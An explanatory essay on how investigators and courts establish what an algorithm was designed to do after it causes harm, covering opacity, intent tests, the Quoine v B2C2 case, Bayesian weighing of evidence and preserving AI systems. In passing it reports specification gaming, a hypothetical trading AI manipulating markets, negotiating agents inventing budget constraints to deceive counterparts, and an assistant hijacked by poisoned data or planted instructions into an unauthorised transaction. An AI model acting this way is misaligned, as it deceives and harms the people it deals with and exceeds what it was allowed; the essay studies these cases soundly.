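# Establishing what an algorithm was designed to do after it has caused harm

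## What it means to ask what an algorithm was designed to do

An algorithm is a procedure for turning inputs into an output. Firms and public bodies use algorithms to set prices, screen job applicants, trade securities and decide how long an insurer will pay for a patient's care. When one of them harms somebody, a regulator, a court or the firm itself often has to establish its *design intent*, which is what the people who commissioned, built or deployed it meant it to do. Whether someone planned an overcharge, for example, can determine whether it is a fraud or a defect. Design intent is hard to establish, partly because many systems are hard to inspect and partly because the question itself is ambiguous.

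An invented case shows the ambiguity. A manager at an online pharmacy asks the engineers for a pricing program that will raise profit on vitamins and similar goods without driving customers away. The engineers specify a program that estimates how likely each customer is to buy at each price, picks the most profitable price on average up to 10 percent above the list price, and sends it to an employee for approval. The finished program charges housebound customers the most, since they seldom shop elsewhere, and a bug removes the 10 percent limit on repeat orders. A year later, the pharmacy starts using the program for insulin and stops requiring an employee's approval. A housebound customer then pays $35 for insulin with a list price of $25.

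### Four answers to one question

There are four fair answers to the question of what the program was designed to do, and a lawyer could make any of them sound like the only one. The manager's *request* was for more profit on vitamins with no loss of customers. The engineers' *specification* was for the most profitable price under a ceiling, subject to approval. The program's *behaviour* was to charge people more when they had nowhere else to go. The pharmacy's *use* of it was to price insulin automatically.

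Any two of them can differ. The manager wanted to keep customers, but under the specification the program would give up a few of them for a higher margin on the rest. The program's behaviour exceeds the ceiling set in the specification. The request and the behaviour differ over housebound customers, whom the manager never mentioned. The use differs from all the others. The manager asked about vitamins, the engineers specified a human check, and watching the program price vitamins would not have shown anyone how it would price insulin.

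Software engineers have long worked with the gap between a request and its specification. *The role of formalism in system requirements* (2019) separates requirements (the properties that matter to users and their surroundings) from specifications (the technical properties of the system), but notes that the line blurs as engineers break a large requirement into smaller ones. No one can prove that a specification captures what its sponsor wanted. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) raises the question of what standard one would judge it against, and says that "a 20 page spec won't be correct".

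For systems that learn from data, Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, draw a similar distinction with three terms. The ideal specification is a hypothetical description of everything the designer wants, the design specification is the simplified stand-in that the designer builds in, and the revealed specification is what the system turns out to do. Their example is a résumé-screening tool at Amazon. The company wanted the tool to rate strong candidates highly, but its engineers trained it on the résumés of people Amazon had already hired, so it favored résumés that resembled theirs. After some months, the engineers found that it marked down résumés containing words such as "women's". An investigator should note that the ideal specification may exist only in somebody's head. If a pharmacy manager privately wanted captive customers to pay more but wrote only "improve margins",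 the written request would look harmless even though the program did exactly what the manager hoped.

A gap between specification and behaviour ordinarily counts as a bug. *A logical framework to model software development by multiple agents* (2022) contrasts programmers, who revise a program when it disagrees with its specification, with scientists, who revise a theory when it disagrees with the world. In practice, programmers sometimes revise the specification instead. This matters to an investigator because a team that rewrites its specification to fit a harmful behaviour has probably seen the behaviour and decided to accept it.

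A learning system can fail because its specification is wrong, or despite a correct one. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that meets the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. Rudner and Toner mention a boat in a racing video game that earned the most points by circling a harbour and repeatedly catching fire instead of finishing the race. Its specification did not express what the designers wanted. DeepMind (2022) described goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal even though its designers specified the right one. No one asked for the resulting behaviour in either case, but an investigator can read the cause in a document or formula only when the failure is specification gaming.

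Use is the easiest of the four to overlook, because the evidence of it may lie entirely outside the software. UnitedHealth, the American insurer, had a tool called nH Predict that estimated how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. Cofone recounts in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* that the company described it as a "care-support tool", while the news outlet STAT found that managers had set clinical staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of its predictions. A Senate investigation later found that the company's denial rate for such care had more than doubled after the tool went live. An engineer could read every line of a program like that and find only a genuine forecast, because it was managers who turned the forecast into a limit by setting the target.

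A system's behaviour is evidence of design intent, sometimes very good evidence, but intent belongs to people. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, makes the same point about the law, that programs have no intent and the most anyone can glean from one is what goals its creators or users had and what means they allowed it. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, recommends starting from the assumption that a system's outputs are precisely what it was designed to produce, an idea usually quoted as "the purpose of a system is what it does" and credited to the cyberneticist Stafford Beer. That assumption has merit as a habit of suspicion, especially towards an institution that has watched the same harm for years and changed nothing, but it fails as a definition of purpose. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* points out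 that a bus system emits carbon dioxide but exists for transport. If every effect were a purpose, the pharmacy's broken ceiling would be a purpose too, and nobody could ever prove or disprove an accident.

### Code, settings and weights

How much anyone can learn about what a program was designed to do depends on whether they have its source code or only its compiled code. Programmers write *source code*, text in a language such as C that a trained person can read. A compiler translates it into *compiled code*, the instructions a machine runs, and usually removes the comments and variable names. A decompiler can translate some of the compiled code back, but rarely into the original text.

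Suppose a programmer at the pharmacy had written this line:

`if customer.housebound: price = price * 1.4`

A line of source code that charges a named group more shows who pays more and how much more. Because the condition names the group, the line also shows that somebody knew. Such a line has few innocent explanations, though if an AI coding tool wrote it, the investigator will want the instructions that a person gave the tool. After compiling and decompiling, the same line might appear as a test on an unnamed variable followed by a multiplication, and its purpose would be much harder to see. Even intact source code can mislead. Bathaee gives the example of encryption, which criminals use, as does everyone else.

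Many programs also read *calibration settings*, numbers that engineers store separately from the code so that they can adjust a product without rewriting the code. The pharmacy's ceiling might be a setting of 1.10. Someone who raised it to 1.50 would alter every customer's bill without changing the code. That person might not work for the same company as the programmers. Such settings mattered a good deal in the Volkswagen diesel case.

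A *trained model* differs from a program whose rules were written by hand. Bathaee compares two imaginary programs for university admissions. One multiplies an applicant's test score by 10 and grade average by 6, adjusts for the difficulty of the school, and admits the top tenth. An investigator can ask its author why they chose those numbers. The other program derives its own selection method from past applicants' scores and the university's past decisions. It may pick up preferences from those decisions without anyone writing them down.

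The simplest version of such learning is a formula for predicting how fast a person runs a mile:

predicted time = A × height + B × weight + C × age

Training means trying different values of A, B and C on many runners until the error (the difference between predicted and actual times) is as small as possible. The resulting values are the model's *weights*, which are unrelated to the runner's weight in the formula. If C comes out at 0.05 minutes, each year of age adds three seconds to the prediction. Nobody decided on three seconds, but the number is informative because it summarises the runners in the data.

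In a large neural network, even this modest reading is usually unavailable, because a weight sets the strength of one connection among a great many and its effect depends on the others. Bathaee wrote in 2018 that no single artificial neuron holds a distinct part of the decision. That now looks too strong, and Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, point to rigorous methods for interpreting such models. Better interpretation can show what a model learned from its data, but not whether anyone wanted the model to learn it.

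People do write down one thing in a trained system that resembles a purpose: the *objective*, the quantity that training pushes the model to increase or reduce. In the mile-time formula it is the error. The pharmacy has one too, which its program applies each time it sets a price:

expected profit = (price − cost) × probability that the customer buys

If insulin costs the pharmacy $20, the program compares the expected profit at each price. A customer with several pharmacies nearby has a 90 percent chance of buying at $25 and a 20 percent chance at $35, so the expected profits are $4.50 and $3.00, and the program picks $25. A housebound customer has a 95 percent chance of buying at $25 and a 90 percent chance at $35, so the expected profits are $4.75 and $13.50, and the program picks $35. Housebound customers pay 40 percent more, just as they would under the hand-written line, but the higher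 price results from the profit calculation, and no instruction mentions them.

So an objective is real but thin evidence of design intent. Bathaee imagines a securities-trading program whose makers tell it to maximise profit. Everyone can see the goal, but the makers beforehand and a court afterwards may not know whether the program reaches it by manipulating the market. Other evidence of intent might come from the choices people made around the model, such as which data to train it on, which limits to impose, and whether to keep selling the product once the results came in.

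### Kinds of opacity

*Opacity* is the condition of a system whose workings an investigator cannot see or cannot understand. *Deep opacity and AI* (Müller, 2025) treats it as a relation between a person and a system, so a system can be opaque to one person and not to another. The usual starting point is Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the machine 'thinks'*, which distinguished deliberate secrecy by firms or states, technical illiteracy, and the opacity that machine-learning algorithms produce at scale. For an investigation, it helps to split Burrell's last category into opacity caused by size and opacity caused by machine learning, because software can be too large to understand even if it does not use machine learning.

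Opacity that comes from secrecy does not affect an algorithm's makers. Müller calls this kind of opacity "shallow", because a bank that refuses a loan with the words "the system has decided" could find out the reason if it wanted to. But if the pharmacy had bought its program from a vendor, its own managers might know no more about the code than its customers do.

The engineers have technical expertise that judges, customers and often the executives who approved the system lack. Cofone warns that whoever oversees a decision may defer to a technical authority they cannot check. An expert witness can solve most of this problem, but hiring one costs money.

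*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) observes that people who could in principle understand a machine may be unable to in practice, because it has too many nodes, connections or weights to go through. Large hand-written programs present a milder form of the same difficulty. Perhaps no single engineer has read the whole program, but the team can usually explain its parts. Scale can also be a problem for institutions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which extends Burrell's scheme, gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, where more than 1,250 devices exceed the capacity for review.

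A system is *designer-opaque* when even its makers cannot fully explain or predict it. More than any other source of opacity, learning from data makes a system opaque to its makers as well as to everyone else. Müller calls the result "standard" opacity because general discussions usually have this kind in mind. Unlike shallow opacity, it affects experts too. One cause is the size of the model, and Bathaee adds another, the number of variables it uses at once. A model that sorts people by height and weight draws a line on a flat graph, which anyone can look at. With three variables the line becomes a plane, and with a thousand no one can picture the boundary, even if the method behind it is simple.

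Designer-opacity is a real limit, but also a convenient excuse. Cofone and Strandburg argue that decision-makers control the degree of opacity because they choose the algorithm, and that a more explainable model often performs only slightly worse. Some critics go further and blame poor record-keeping more than mathematics. Much can still be examined without understanding the model. According to the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, about nine in ten appeals against nH Predict denials succeeded, but fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. These figures suggest that the system made many mistakes and that few were corrected. An engineer who testifies that no one knows why the program chose $35 may be telling the truth, but can still say what the objective was, what data went in, and who saw the test results.

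### How much an investigator can reach

Opacity also depends on what the investigator holds. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, define three levels by the material within reach:

- *White-box access* covers the model and its training records: weights, saved earlier versions, training settings, data, and the process that produced them. The company that built the model typically has it.
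- *Grey-box access* covers logs and deployment settings, including the standing instructions given to a language model and the record of actions it took, but not the weights or training data. A firm that runs someone else's model is usually in this position, which is the most common one.
- *Black-box access* covers inputs and outputs only. An outside regulator often starts here and needs the developer's cooperation to get further.

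For hand-written software, source code takes the place of weights. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that real access doesn't always fit these levels. An investigator may have the weights but not the data, or the logs but not the instructions.

How much an investigator can establish depends on what they can access. In one example, a financial firm's AI assistant begins steering clients toward a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause might be poisoned training data, a corrupted document store, planted instructions, a model update or weak controls on transactions. The model's developer can check the training data. The firm can match its logs against the documents the assistant retrieved and rerun the parts it controls. The regulator sees the bad advice and has to infer the rest, often by building a model that imitates the original, so its conclusion is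 less certain. The party with the best access is also one of those with something to lose from the findings.

Bathaee uses "black box" in another sense, for systems that are hard to understand even with full access. Nobody can tell how a *strong black box* reached a decision, which information was decisive, or how its variables rank in importance, even by reverse engineering its outputs afterwards. A *weak black box* is also opaque, but an analyst can probe it to rank its variables loosely and, from that ranking, roughly predict what it will do. A system can be a black box in either sense without being one in the other. For example, a regulator may have only black-box access to a ten-line pricing rule on a vendor's server, even though anyone who read the rule would understand it. A strong black box is opaque even to its developer, who has full access.

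Bathaee calls both types idealisations, and the strong type seems rare for the kind of decision that ends up in court. If an investigator can query the pharmacy's program, they can change a customer's record from housebound to mobile, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the price changes. This would establish what the program responds to, but not that anyone intended it to respond that way.

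An investigation therefore has to begin by establishing what the law requires someone to prove about intent, and then preserve the system before anyone updates it. Investigators must then struggle to get access. Once they have it, they read the code, test the behaviour, examine any trained model, and compare the results with the instructions, messages and testimony of the people involved. They need all of this before they can judge whether somebody chose the harmful behaviour and, if the evidence can't settle that, who should bear responsibility anyway.

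## Setting out what has to be proved about intent

Most serious crimes require a guilty mind, or *mens rea*, as well as a harmful act. The required state of mind differs between offences, and many civil claims have their own requirements. An investigator needs to know which state of mind must be proved before collecting evidence, because an email that proves one may not prove another.

### Purpose, knowledge and recklessness

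The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have adapted, ranks states of mind by how much blame they carry. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) sets out the Code's main definitions. A person acts with *purpose* when causing a result is their "conscious object". They act with *knowledge* when they are aware that the result is practically certain, whether or not they want it. *Recklessness* means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. *Negligence* ranks below recklessness and means failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed. It mostly leads to civil claims rather than prosecution.

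Suppose it were a crime to charge housebound patients more for medicine. A pharmacy manager who chose a pricing program because it would charge those patients more would have acted with purpose. A manager who wanted only higher profit, but had read a test report showing that housebound customers were sure to pay 40 percent more, would have acted knowingly. A manager who was warned that the program might single out vulnerable people, and launched it without checking, would probably have been reckless. A manager who never thought of this possibility would have been negligent at most.

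A person can act with the purpose of causing a result even if that result is unlikely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill, and a developer who hopes that a program will rig a market has that purpose even if the program will probably fail. Knowledge, however, depends on how probable the result is. In the standard example, a man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not want to kill the passengers, but he knows that they are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes.

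Purpose, knowledge and recklessness all require a court to decide what the defendant actually foresaw, which nobody can observe. Ashton recounts an English murder trial in which the judge told the jurors that they "cannot take the top of a man's head off" and look inside. They had to judge by what the defendant did and said, and by the circumstances.

### Three kinds of intent test

Bathaee argues that this method fails when a black-box AI system caused the harm. Bathaee sorts intent tests into three groups and gives a reason why each fails.

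Under an *effect intent* test, such as the one for market manipulation, the claimant must show that the defendant meant to bring about an unlawful result. In *Braman v. CME Group*, a federal court held that a private claim of manipulating commodity prices requires the "conscious object of influencing prices". Knowing that one's trades might affect prices is not enough.

Bathaee expands the example of a trading program told to maximise profit. The program is now a neural network with access to stock prices, news feeds and a Twitter account. Within months it is reliably profitable. It places orders and rapidly withdraws some of them, and it has learned to retweet news articles before and after its trades. Then a stock it often trades crashes within seconds, the program profits, and investors sue. The designer answers that nobody told it to spread false stories or place phantom orders. Bathaee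 expects the designer to win, because the conduct of such a program may be no evidence of what its designer or user intended. Even omitting a rule against manipulation looks like carelessness, which is less than the test requires.

*Basis intent* tests concern a person's reasons for acting. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the owner of three of the four ski mountains at a resort refused to sell lift tickets to the owner of the fourth, even at full retail price. The refusal made no business sense except as a way to drive out a rival, and the US Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company.

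Suppose a software company uses AI to strip poorly performing features from its product, and the AI removes one that a competitor depends on. The AI may have removed it because the feature was slow, or because it had profit figures and found that hurting competitors increased profits. Or the company may have deployed the AI because it expected this result. Bathaee argues that basis tests fail because, if nobody can recover the grounds of the decision, nobody can show that the company's stated reason is a pretext.

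A *gatekeeping intent* test limits which claims can go ahead. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a law with neutral aims does not breach the Constitution merely because it burdens one race more than another; the challenger also needs evidence of discriminatory intent. Bathaee applies this test to a judge who follows the recommendations of an AI system trained on past sentences. If those sentences were biased and home address correlates with race, the system may repeat the bias, but the judge has no discriminatory intent and defendants can point only to a pattern of outcomes. Bathaee argues that courts may dismiss the case before discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, so no expert ever examines the system. Even an examination might not settle the matter. An expert might find that address ranks third or fourth in importance overall, yet it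 could decide one defendant's sentence and have no effect on another's.

### What it would mean for an algorithm to intend something

If a program's conduct reveals so little about its makers, one response is to ask what the program itself was aiming at. Ashton defines intent in ways that apply to an algorithm without assuming it has a mind. These definitions use the structure of criminal law and depend on facts that someone with access to the program could, in principle, check.

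A program *directly intends* a result if it could have acted otherwise, it can observe or infer the result, its own model predicts that its action can cause the result, and the result is its aim. The aim may be explicit or implicit. It is implicit if some other available action was less likely to cause the result. The program also directly intends any intermediate step it must bring about to reach a directly intended result. A program *obliquely intends* a side effect if it estimates that the side effect is almost certain to follow from its action or from the success of its plan. It has *ulterior intent* if it is now committed to a later action should some foreseeable condition arise, and it would then intend the result of that action.

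Suppose the makers of a trading program tell it only to maximise profit. A stock stands at $10.00. The program places very large sell orders, which frighten other traders, and the price drops to $9.90. It buys 10,000 shares, cancels the sell orders, waits for the price to recover and sells for a gain of $1,000.

- The program directly intended the profit, since profit is its objective.
- It directly intended the fall in price too, provided it predicted the fall, because there was no gain without it. Its makers never mentioned moving prices.
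- It obliquely intended the losses of the people who sold at $9.90, but only if its model of the market includes other traders' losses. If the model covers nothing except prices and its own account, the condition fails.
- It had an ulterior intent to cancel the sell orders from the moment it placed them, if it runs on a fixed policy of cancelling once the price has dropped.

Ulterior intent matters most here because spoofing consists of placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they are filled. But many honest programs meet the same definition. For example, a dealer's program that offers shares at $10.05 and withdraws the offer whenever the market moves is also committed to cancelling under a foreseeable condition. The spoofing program differs because it works only if its orders mislead somebody. Ashton's rule about intermediate steps captures that difference better than the definition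 of ulterior intent does.

An earlier paper, *Definitions of Intent for AI Derived From Common Law* (Ashton, 2020), shows how an investigator might run such a test. In its example, a delivery drone crosses a city represented as a grid of nine squares, with a no-fly zone in the middle. The direct route through the zone is 2.8 units long, and a route around it is 3.4. In one version, the drone flies straight through. In another, it sets off around the zone and the wind blows it in. The drone enters the forbidden square both times, but its stored estimate of the journey's length is 2.8 in the first version and 3.4 in the second, which indicates the route it had planned. An investigator would need white-box access to compare these estimates, because they can't be seen from the flight path alone.

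Read literally, the implicit aim clause covers far too much. A trading program can nearly always do nothing, which is less likely to move the price than trading, so any honest order large enough to move the price would count as directly intended price manipulation. The definitions may also cover too little, because many programs learn by trial and error to react to what they observe, without any model of what their actions cause. Ashton warns that if courts insist on foresight, they may find that some designs never intend to break any law, and that their owners escape liability too.

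Even a clear finding would concern the program, not the people behind it. Ashton accepts that intent in an algorithm does not establish intent in its owner, but suggests that it could be useful evidence and would make it harder for the owner to plead ignorance. Both effects depend on whether anyone at the firm ran such a test, or saw its equivalent in the logs, before the harm occurred, because an expert's finding two years later shows only what the owner could have known.

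### Inferred and imputed intent

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), deny that there is an impasse. They argue that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility, not a report on somebody's inner state, and that courts have always inferred it from conduct or imputed it by rule. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), the court enforced the sale of a farm even though the seller said he had signed as a joke, because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. Companies have no minds, yet courts convict them by attributing an employee's state of mind to the company or by adding together what several employees knew. A person who deliberately avoids learning a fact may count as knowing it. Contract statutes already bind a firm to deals that its software makes while no human is watching.

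On this view, a court can attribute an AI system's conduct to the firm that deployed it, much as it attributes an employee's conduct to an employer. If a firm controls a system but can't explain it, Gervais and Nay would let courts hold the lack of explanation against the firm.

Gervais and Nay also report two experiments. In the first, an AI agent had to build a working web server while the researchers' setup obstructed it with missing components, blocked permissions and corrupted files. Across 50 trials it never switched to a different goal. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated 100 software licences. Nobody told them to mislead each other, but they invented budget ceilings and cost constraints to get better terms. Gervais and Nay conclude that a firm that sends such agents into a negotiation will struggle to call their deceptions unforeseeable.

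This reply is persuasive about contracts and employers' liability, but it confuses imputing intent with inferring it, and an investigator has to keep the two separate. A court can impute intent to settle who bears the consequences without learning what anybody meant. Inferring intent means trying to find out what somebody meant, and it works only if the conduct reflects that person's mind. A burglar who tries the back door after finding the front one locked shows his own purpose, but an AI agent that works around obstacles shows what its training and instructions produced, which may not be what its owner wanted. This was Bathaee's objection to effect tests, and the experiments don't answer it. They are relevant to what a firm could foresee, but even on that question, a single coding task and a simulated negotiation are weak evidence for claims about trading or medicine.

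Gervais and Nay themselves call criminal law a harder problem. They suggest looking for recklessness in the decision to deploy a system, and for deliberate blindness in a firm that could have tested it and chose not to. This is sensible, but if a statute requires purpose, proving recklessness supports only a lesser charge.

Bathaee proves less than he claims, because he looks for intent almost entirely inside the program. In his trading example, the designer may not have known on the first day that the system would profit by retweeting. But by the time of the crash, the designer had watched it retweet around its trades for some time, seen the money come in, and left it running. Messages from that period might show that the designer had worked out what it was doing. The software example is odder still, because Bathaee supposes there is evidence that the company wanted to remove the feature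 solely to harm its competitor. That evidence would already prove intent. The black box hides whether the intent affected the AI's choice, which is a question of causation.

A trained model's behaviour alone will seldom prove that anyone had a particular purpose. The proof has to come largely from people and their records, as it did in the American spoofing case *United States v. Coscia*, where the programmer testified. When no such proof exists, there are several ways to assign responsibility, including Bathaee's proposal to tie liability to how transparent and how closely supervised the system was.

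### Whose mind counts, and when

People in a firm know different things at different times. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is a leading decision on whose knowledge matters when software has operated without human intervention.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also supplied most of the standing offers on it, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. In April 2017 its staff changed some passwords and forgot to update the program, so it could no longer get those prices and the number of offers fell. Quoine's system then calculated that two customers, who were trading with borrowed ether, might be unable to repay their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. Almost all the remaining offers to sell came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program had offered ether at up to 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times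 the market price of roughly 0.04. In 13 trades B2C2 received some 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine's main defence was that the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it, which can make a contract void. But no human at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over. The court reasoned that both programs were deterministic, meaning they always produced the same output from the same input and could do only what their programmers had written. It therefore considered the state of mind of Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who had designed B2C2's program almost alone. It asked whether, when he set the price, he knew or ought to have known that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage of the mistake.

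The trial judge considered Boonen's state of mind when he wrote the relevant code. The Singapore Court of Appeal extended the period to the moment of each contract. Otherwise, a programmer who later discovered an error and left the program running to profit from it would escape.

The court's findings of fact favoured Boonen. His program calculated its prices from offers already on the exchange, so he had added an artificial price to keep it working if there were no offers. He chose 10 bitcoin partly to protect B2C2 if a trade went through in such unusual conditions, which he thought unlikely. He had not considered customers trading on borrowed money. The morning after the trades, he emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine presented this as proof that he recognised a mistake. The court replied that the email came too late to show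 what he knew beforehand, and that someone whose trap had just worked would be unlikely to react that way. Quoine had pleaded mistake in two forms. The majority thought that the stricter form, at common law, might fail even without these findings, because the buyers' mistake was about how the exchange would function, not a term of the contract. It left open whether the more flexible form, in equity, covers such mistakes, so that form failed because of what the court found about Boonen's knowledge and conduct.

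Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what Boonen, or anyone in his position, would have thought had he known the circumstances of the trades. Lord Mance thought any trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote. The majority found this test artificial, since both sides had chosen to trade without a human reviewing the trades first. Whether or not the test is fair, it would not help establish design intent, because it concerns what a person would have thought rather than what anyone actually thought.

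The majority's approach suits hand-written code better than trained models. Boonen's mind was the right one to examine because he had picked the number 10 himself and could be asked why. A pricing model with fixed weights can also give the same output for the same input, but no programmer chose any of its prices, so determinism does not fully explain the difference. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for a computer that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own".

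With a trained model, the candidates are the people who set the objective, selected the data, approved the launch and watched the results. The longer period is especially useful here because these people may learn more from watching the model than they knew when they built it. At the pharmacy, the engineers who wrote the profit formula were thinking of vitamins. If a manager saw what housebound customers were paying, and then switched the program to insulin and dropped the human check, the manager's state of mind on that day matters more than what the engineers were thinking a year earlier.

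Knowledge may also be split among employees. One analyst might know that housebound customers pay more, while a colleague in another department knows that the program now prices insulin. A court that adds their knowledge together could find that the company knew both facts. It is harder to see how the court could find that the company had a harmful purpose if neither employee had one.

### How much a piece of evidence proves

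Quoine and the court drew opposite conclusions from the same email. A *likelihood ratio* gives a way to judge what such evidence is worth. It is the number of times more probable the evidence is if someone intended the behaviour than if nobody did:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | intended) ÷ P(evidence | not intended)

A ratio above 1 favours intent, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 means the evidence is useless for deciding intent. If a man who had set a trap would be less likely to send an alarmed email than a man who had not set one, the ratio for Boonen's email was below 1.

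Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest when written in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of intent before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. Odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, are therefore a probability of 0.25 ÷ 1.25, which is 20 percent.

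Suppose an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 4 that somebody at the pharmacy meant housebound customers to pay more. The first piece of evidence is that they did pay more. If somebody intended this, the chance of it happening is 0.9, since even deliberate plans sometimes fail. If nobody did, the chance is still 0.6, because a program that maximises profit tends to charge more to customers who can't shop elsewhere. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, so the posterior odds are 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, and the probability of intent rises from 20 percent to about 27 percent.

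In a second case, the investigator starts from the same odds and finds the hand-written line that charges housebound customers 40 percent more. Suppose the chance of finding such a line is 0.9 if someone intended the overcharge and 0.001 if no one did, perhaps because a programmer left a test in by accident. The ratio is 900, the posterior odds are 0.25 × 900 = 225, and the probability of intent is 225 ÷ 226, or about 99.6 percent.

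All these numbers are invented, and people will disagree most about the prior odds. To show how much that disagreement matters, the table adds a more trusting investigator whose prior odds are 1 to 99.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of intent, starting from 20% | Probability of intent, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housebound customers paid more | 1.5 | 27% | 1.5% |
| A line of code singles them out | 900 | 99.6% | 90% |

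The two investigators still disagree about as much as before when they know only of the harm, but after reading the line of code, both think that intent is very likely.

Harm is usually weak evidence of intent because accidents, bad data and innocent objectives cause so much of it. Evidence points more strongly to intent when it would be unlikely without it. The severity of the harm often has no bearing on that likelihood, since a fatal error may be as easy to make as a trivial one.

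Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when the pieces of evidence are independent of each other, both on the assumption that somebody intended the behaviour and on the assumption that nobody did. Ten customers overcharged by one program using the same method don't meet this condition. Counting each customer as separate evidence with a ratio of 1.5 would give a combined ratio of about 58 and wrongly raise the probability of intent from 20 percent to 94 percent. It's also easy to count the harm twice. Investigators seldom open a case unless someone has been hurt, so if the prior odds come from earlier cases of overcharging, those odds already include the harm, and its ratio is 1.

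In these terms, Bathaee's strongest point is that the behaviour of a black-box system often has a ratio close to 1. This doesn't affect the ratios of other evidence, which depend on the state of mind in question. For example, a pharmacy manager who wanted to exploit housebound customers and one who cared only about total profit could both have received the test report that warned about those customers. The report is therefore weak evidence of purpose, but it is strong evidence of knowledge if the manager opened it and replied before the launch.

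## Preserving the system and its records as they were

A manager's reply to a test report can prove what the manager knew only if somebody kept the report and it describes the program that set the prices. An investigator who comes to the pharmacy in June to look into an overcharge from January may find that the pricing program has changed. The engineers may have retrained the model on the spring's sales, or somebody may have quietly restored the 10 percent ceiling.

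If the pharmacy rents its model, the change may have happened at the provider, the company that supplies the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that a provider may update or retire a model without notice between the incident and the investigation, so that nobody outside the company can query the version that caused the harm. In systems built on language models, two other parts can also change. A firm can rewrite the model's standing instructions in a minute. It may also run a *retrieval store*, a collection of documents that the system searches for material to add to each question. Staff often add and remove documents, so the same question can get a different answer even if the model has not changed.

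Even a system preserved unchanged may give different outputs for the same input. A large language model (LLM) writes in small pieces of text called tokens. It calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one, partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so its answer should be the same every time. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines reports giving an LLM the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

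The cause was rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. One customer's answer therefore depends slightly on how many other people were using the service at the time.

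This means that if a firm reruns a customer's question a few times and cannot reproduce the problem, it has only weak evidence that the problem never occurred. Suppose a harmful answer turns up in 8 runs out of 1,000, as "New York City" did. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* replays is 1 − 0.992ⁿ. Ten replays give a chance of about 8 percent, and reaching 95 percent takes 373.

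### The order in which evidence disappears

Investigators of ordinary computers collect the most fleeting evidence first, starting with memory and ending with archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar *order of volatility* for AI systems, from the evidence that vanishes soonest to the evidence that lasts longest:

1. Accelerator memory holds the intermediate calculations on the chips that run the model. The system may overwrite them within a single request, and recovering them usually requires monitoring tools that somebody installed beforehand.
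2. The assembled context is the full text the model received, including the user's question, the standing instructions and any retrieved documents. Unless the firm logs it, it usually disappears with the request.
3. Network traffic includes requests, responses and commands that the system sends to other software. An investigator can have it only if somebody was already recording.
4. The server's ordinary memory holds the current state of the software around the model. Investigators know how to copy such memory, but have few tools for making sense of AI software in the copy.
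5. Logs list past requests and responses and can show which model handled each one. They are easy to recover if the firm kept any.
6. The retrieval store is easy to copy, but the copy shows only the documents in it on the day of copying.
7. Action records and stored memory show what an AI agent did and what it saved for later use, if the surrounding software recorded them.
8. The model's weights and saved earlier versions are stable, and simple to copy for whoever has them.
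9. The training data and the records of how the developer used it last longest. They often reveal most about where a behaviour came from.

As a rule, investigators first collect the accessible evidence that will disappear soonest, even if more durable evidence would prove more. They then compute a *hash* of each file, which is a short string that a standard formula derives from the file's contents. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, so anyone can check later that the copy is intact. They also keep a log of everyone who has handled the evidence, known as the chain of custody.

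The ranking is a sensible default, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not tested it on a body of real investigations, and some systems would need a different one. If the pharmacy retrains its model every night and overwrites the old weights, the weights it used on a given day in January are gone by the next morning, well before most firms would delete their logs. The list also covers what a system did and why, but omits the emails, chat messages and meeting notes that may show what somebody wanted. A firm may delete chat messages automatically after a month or two, so anyone investigating design intent should ask it on the first day to suspend that deletion.

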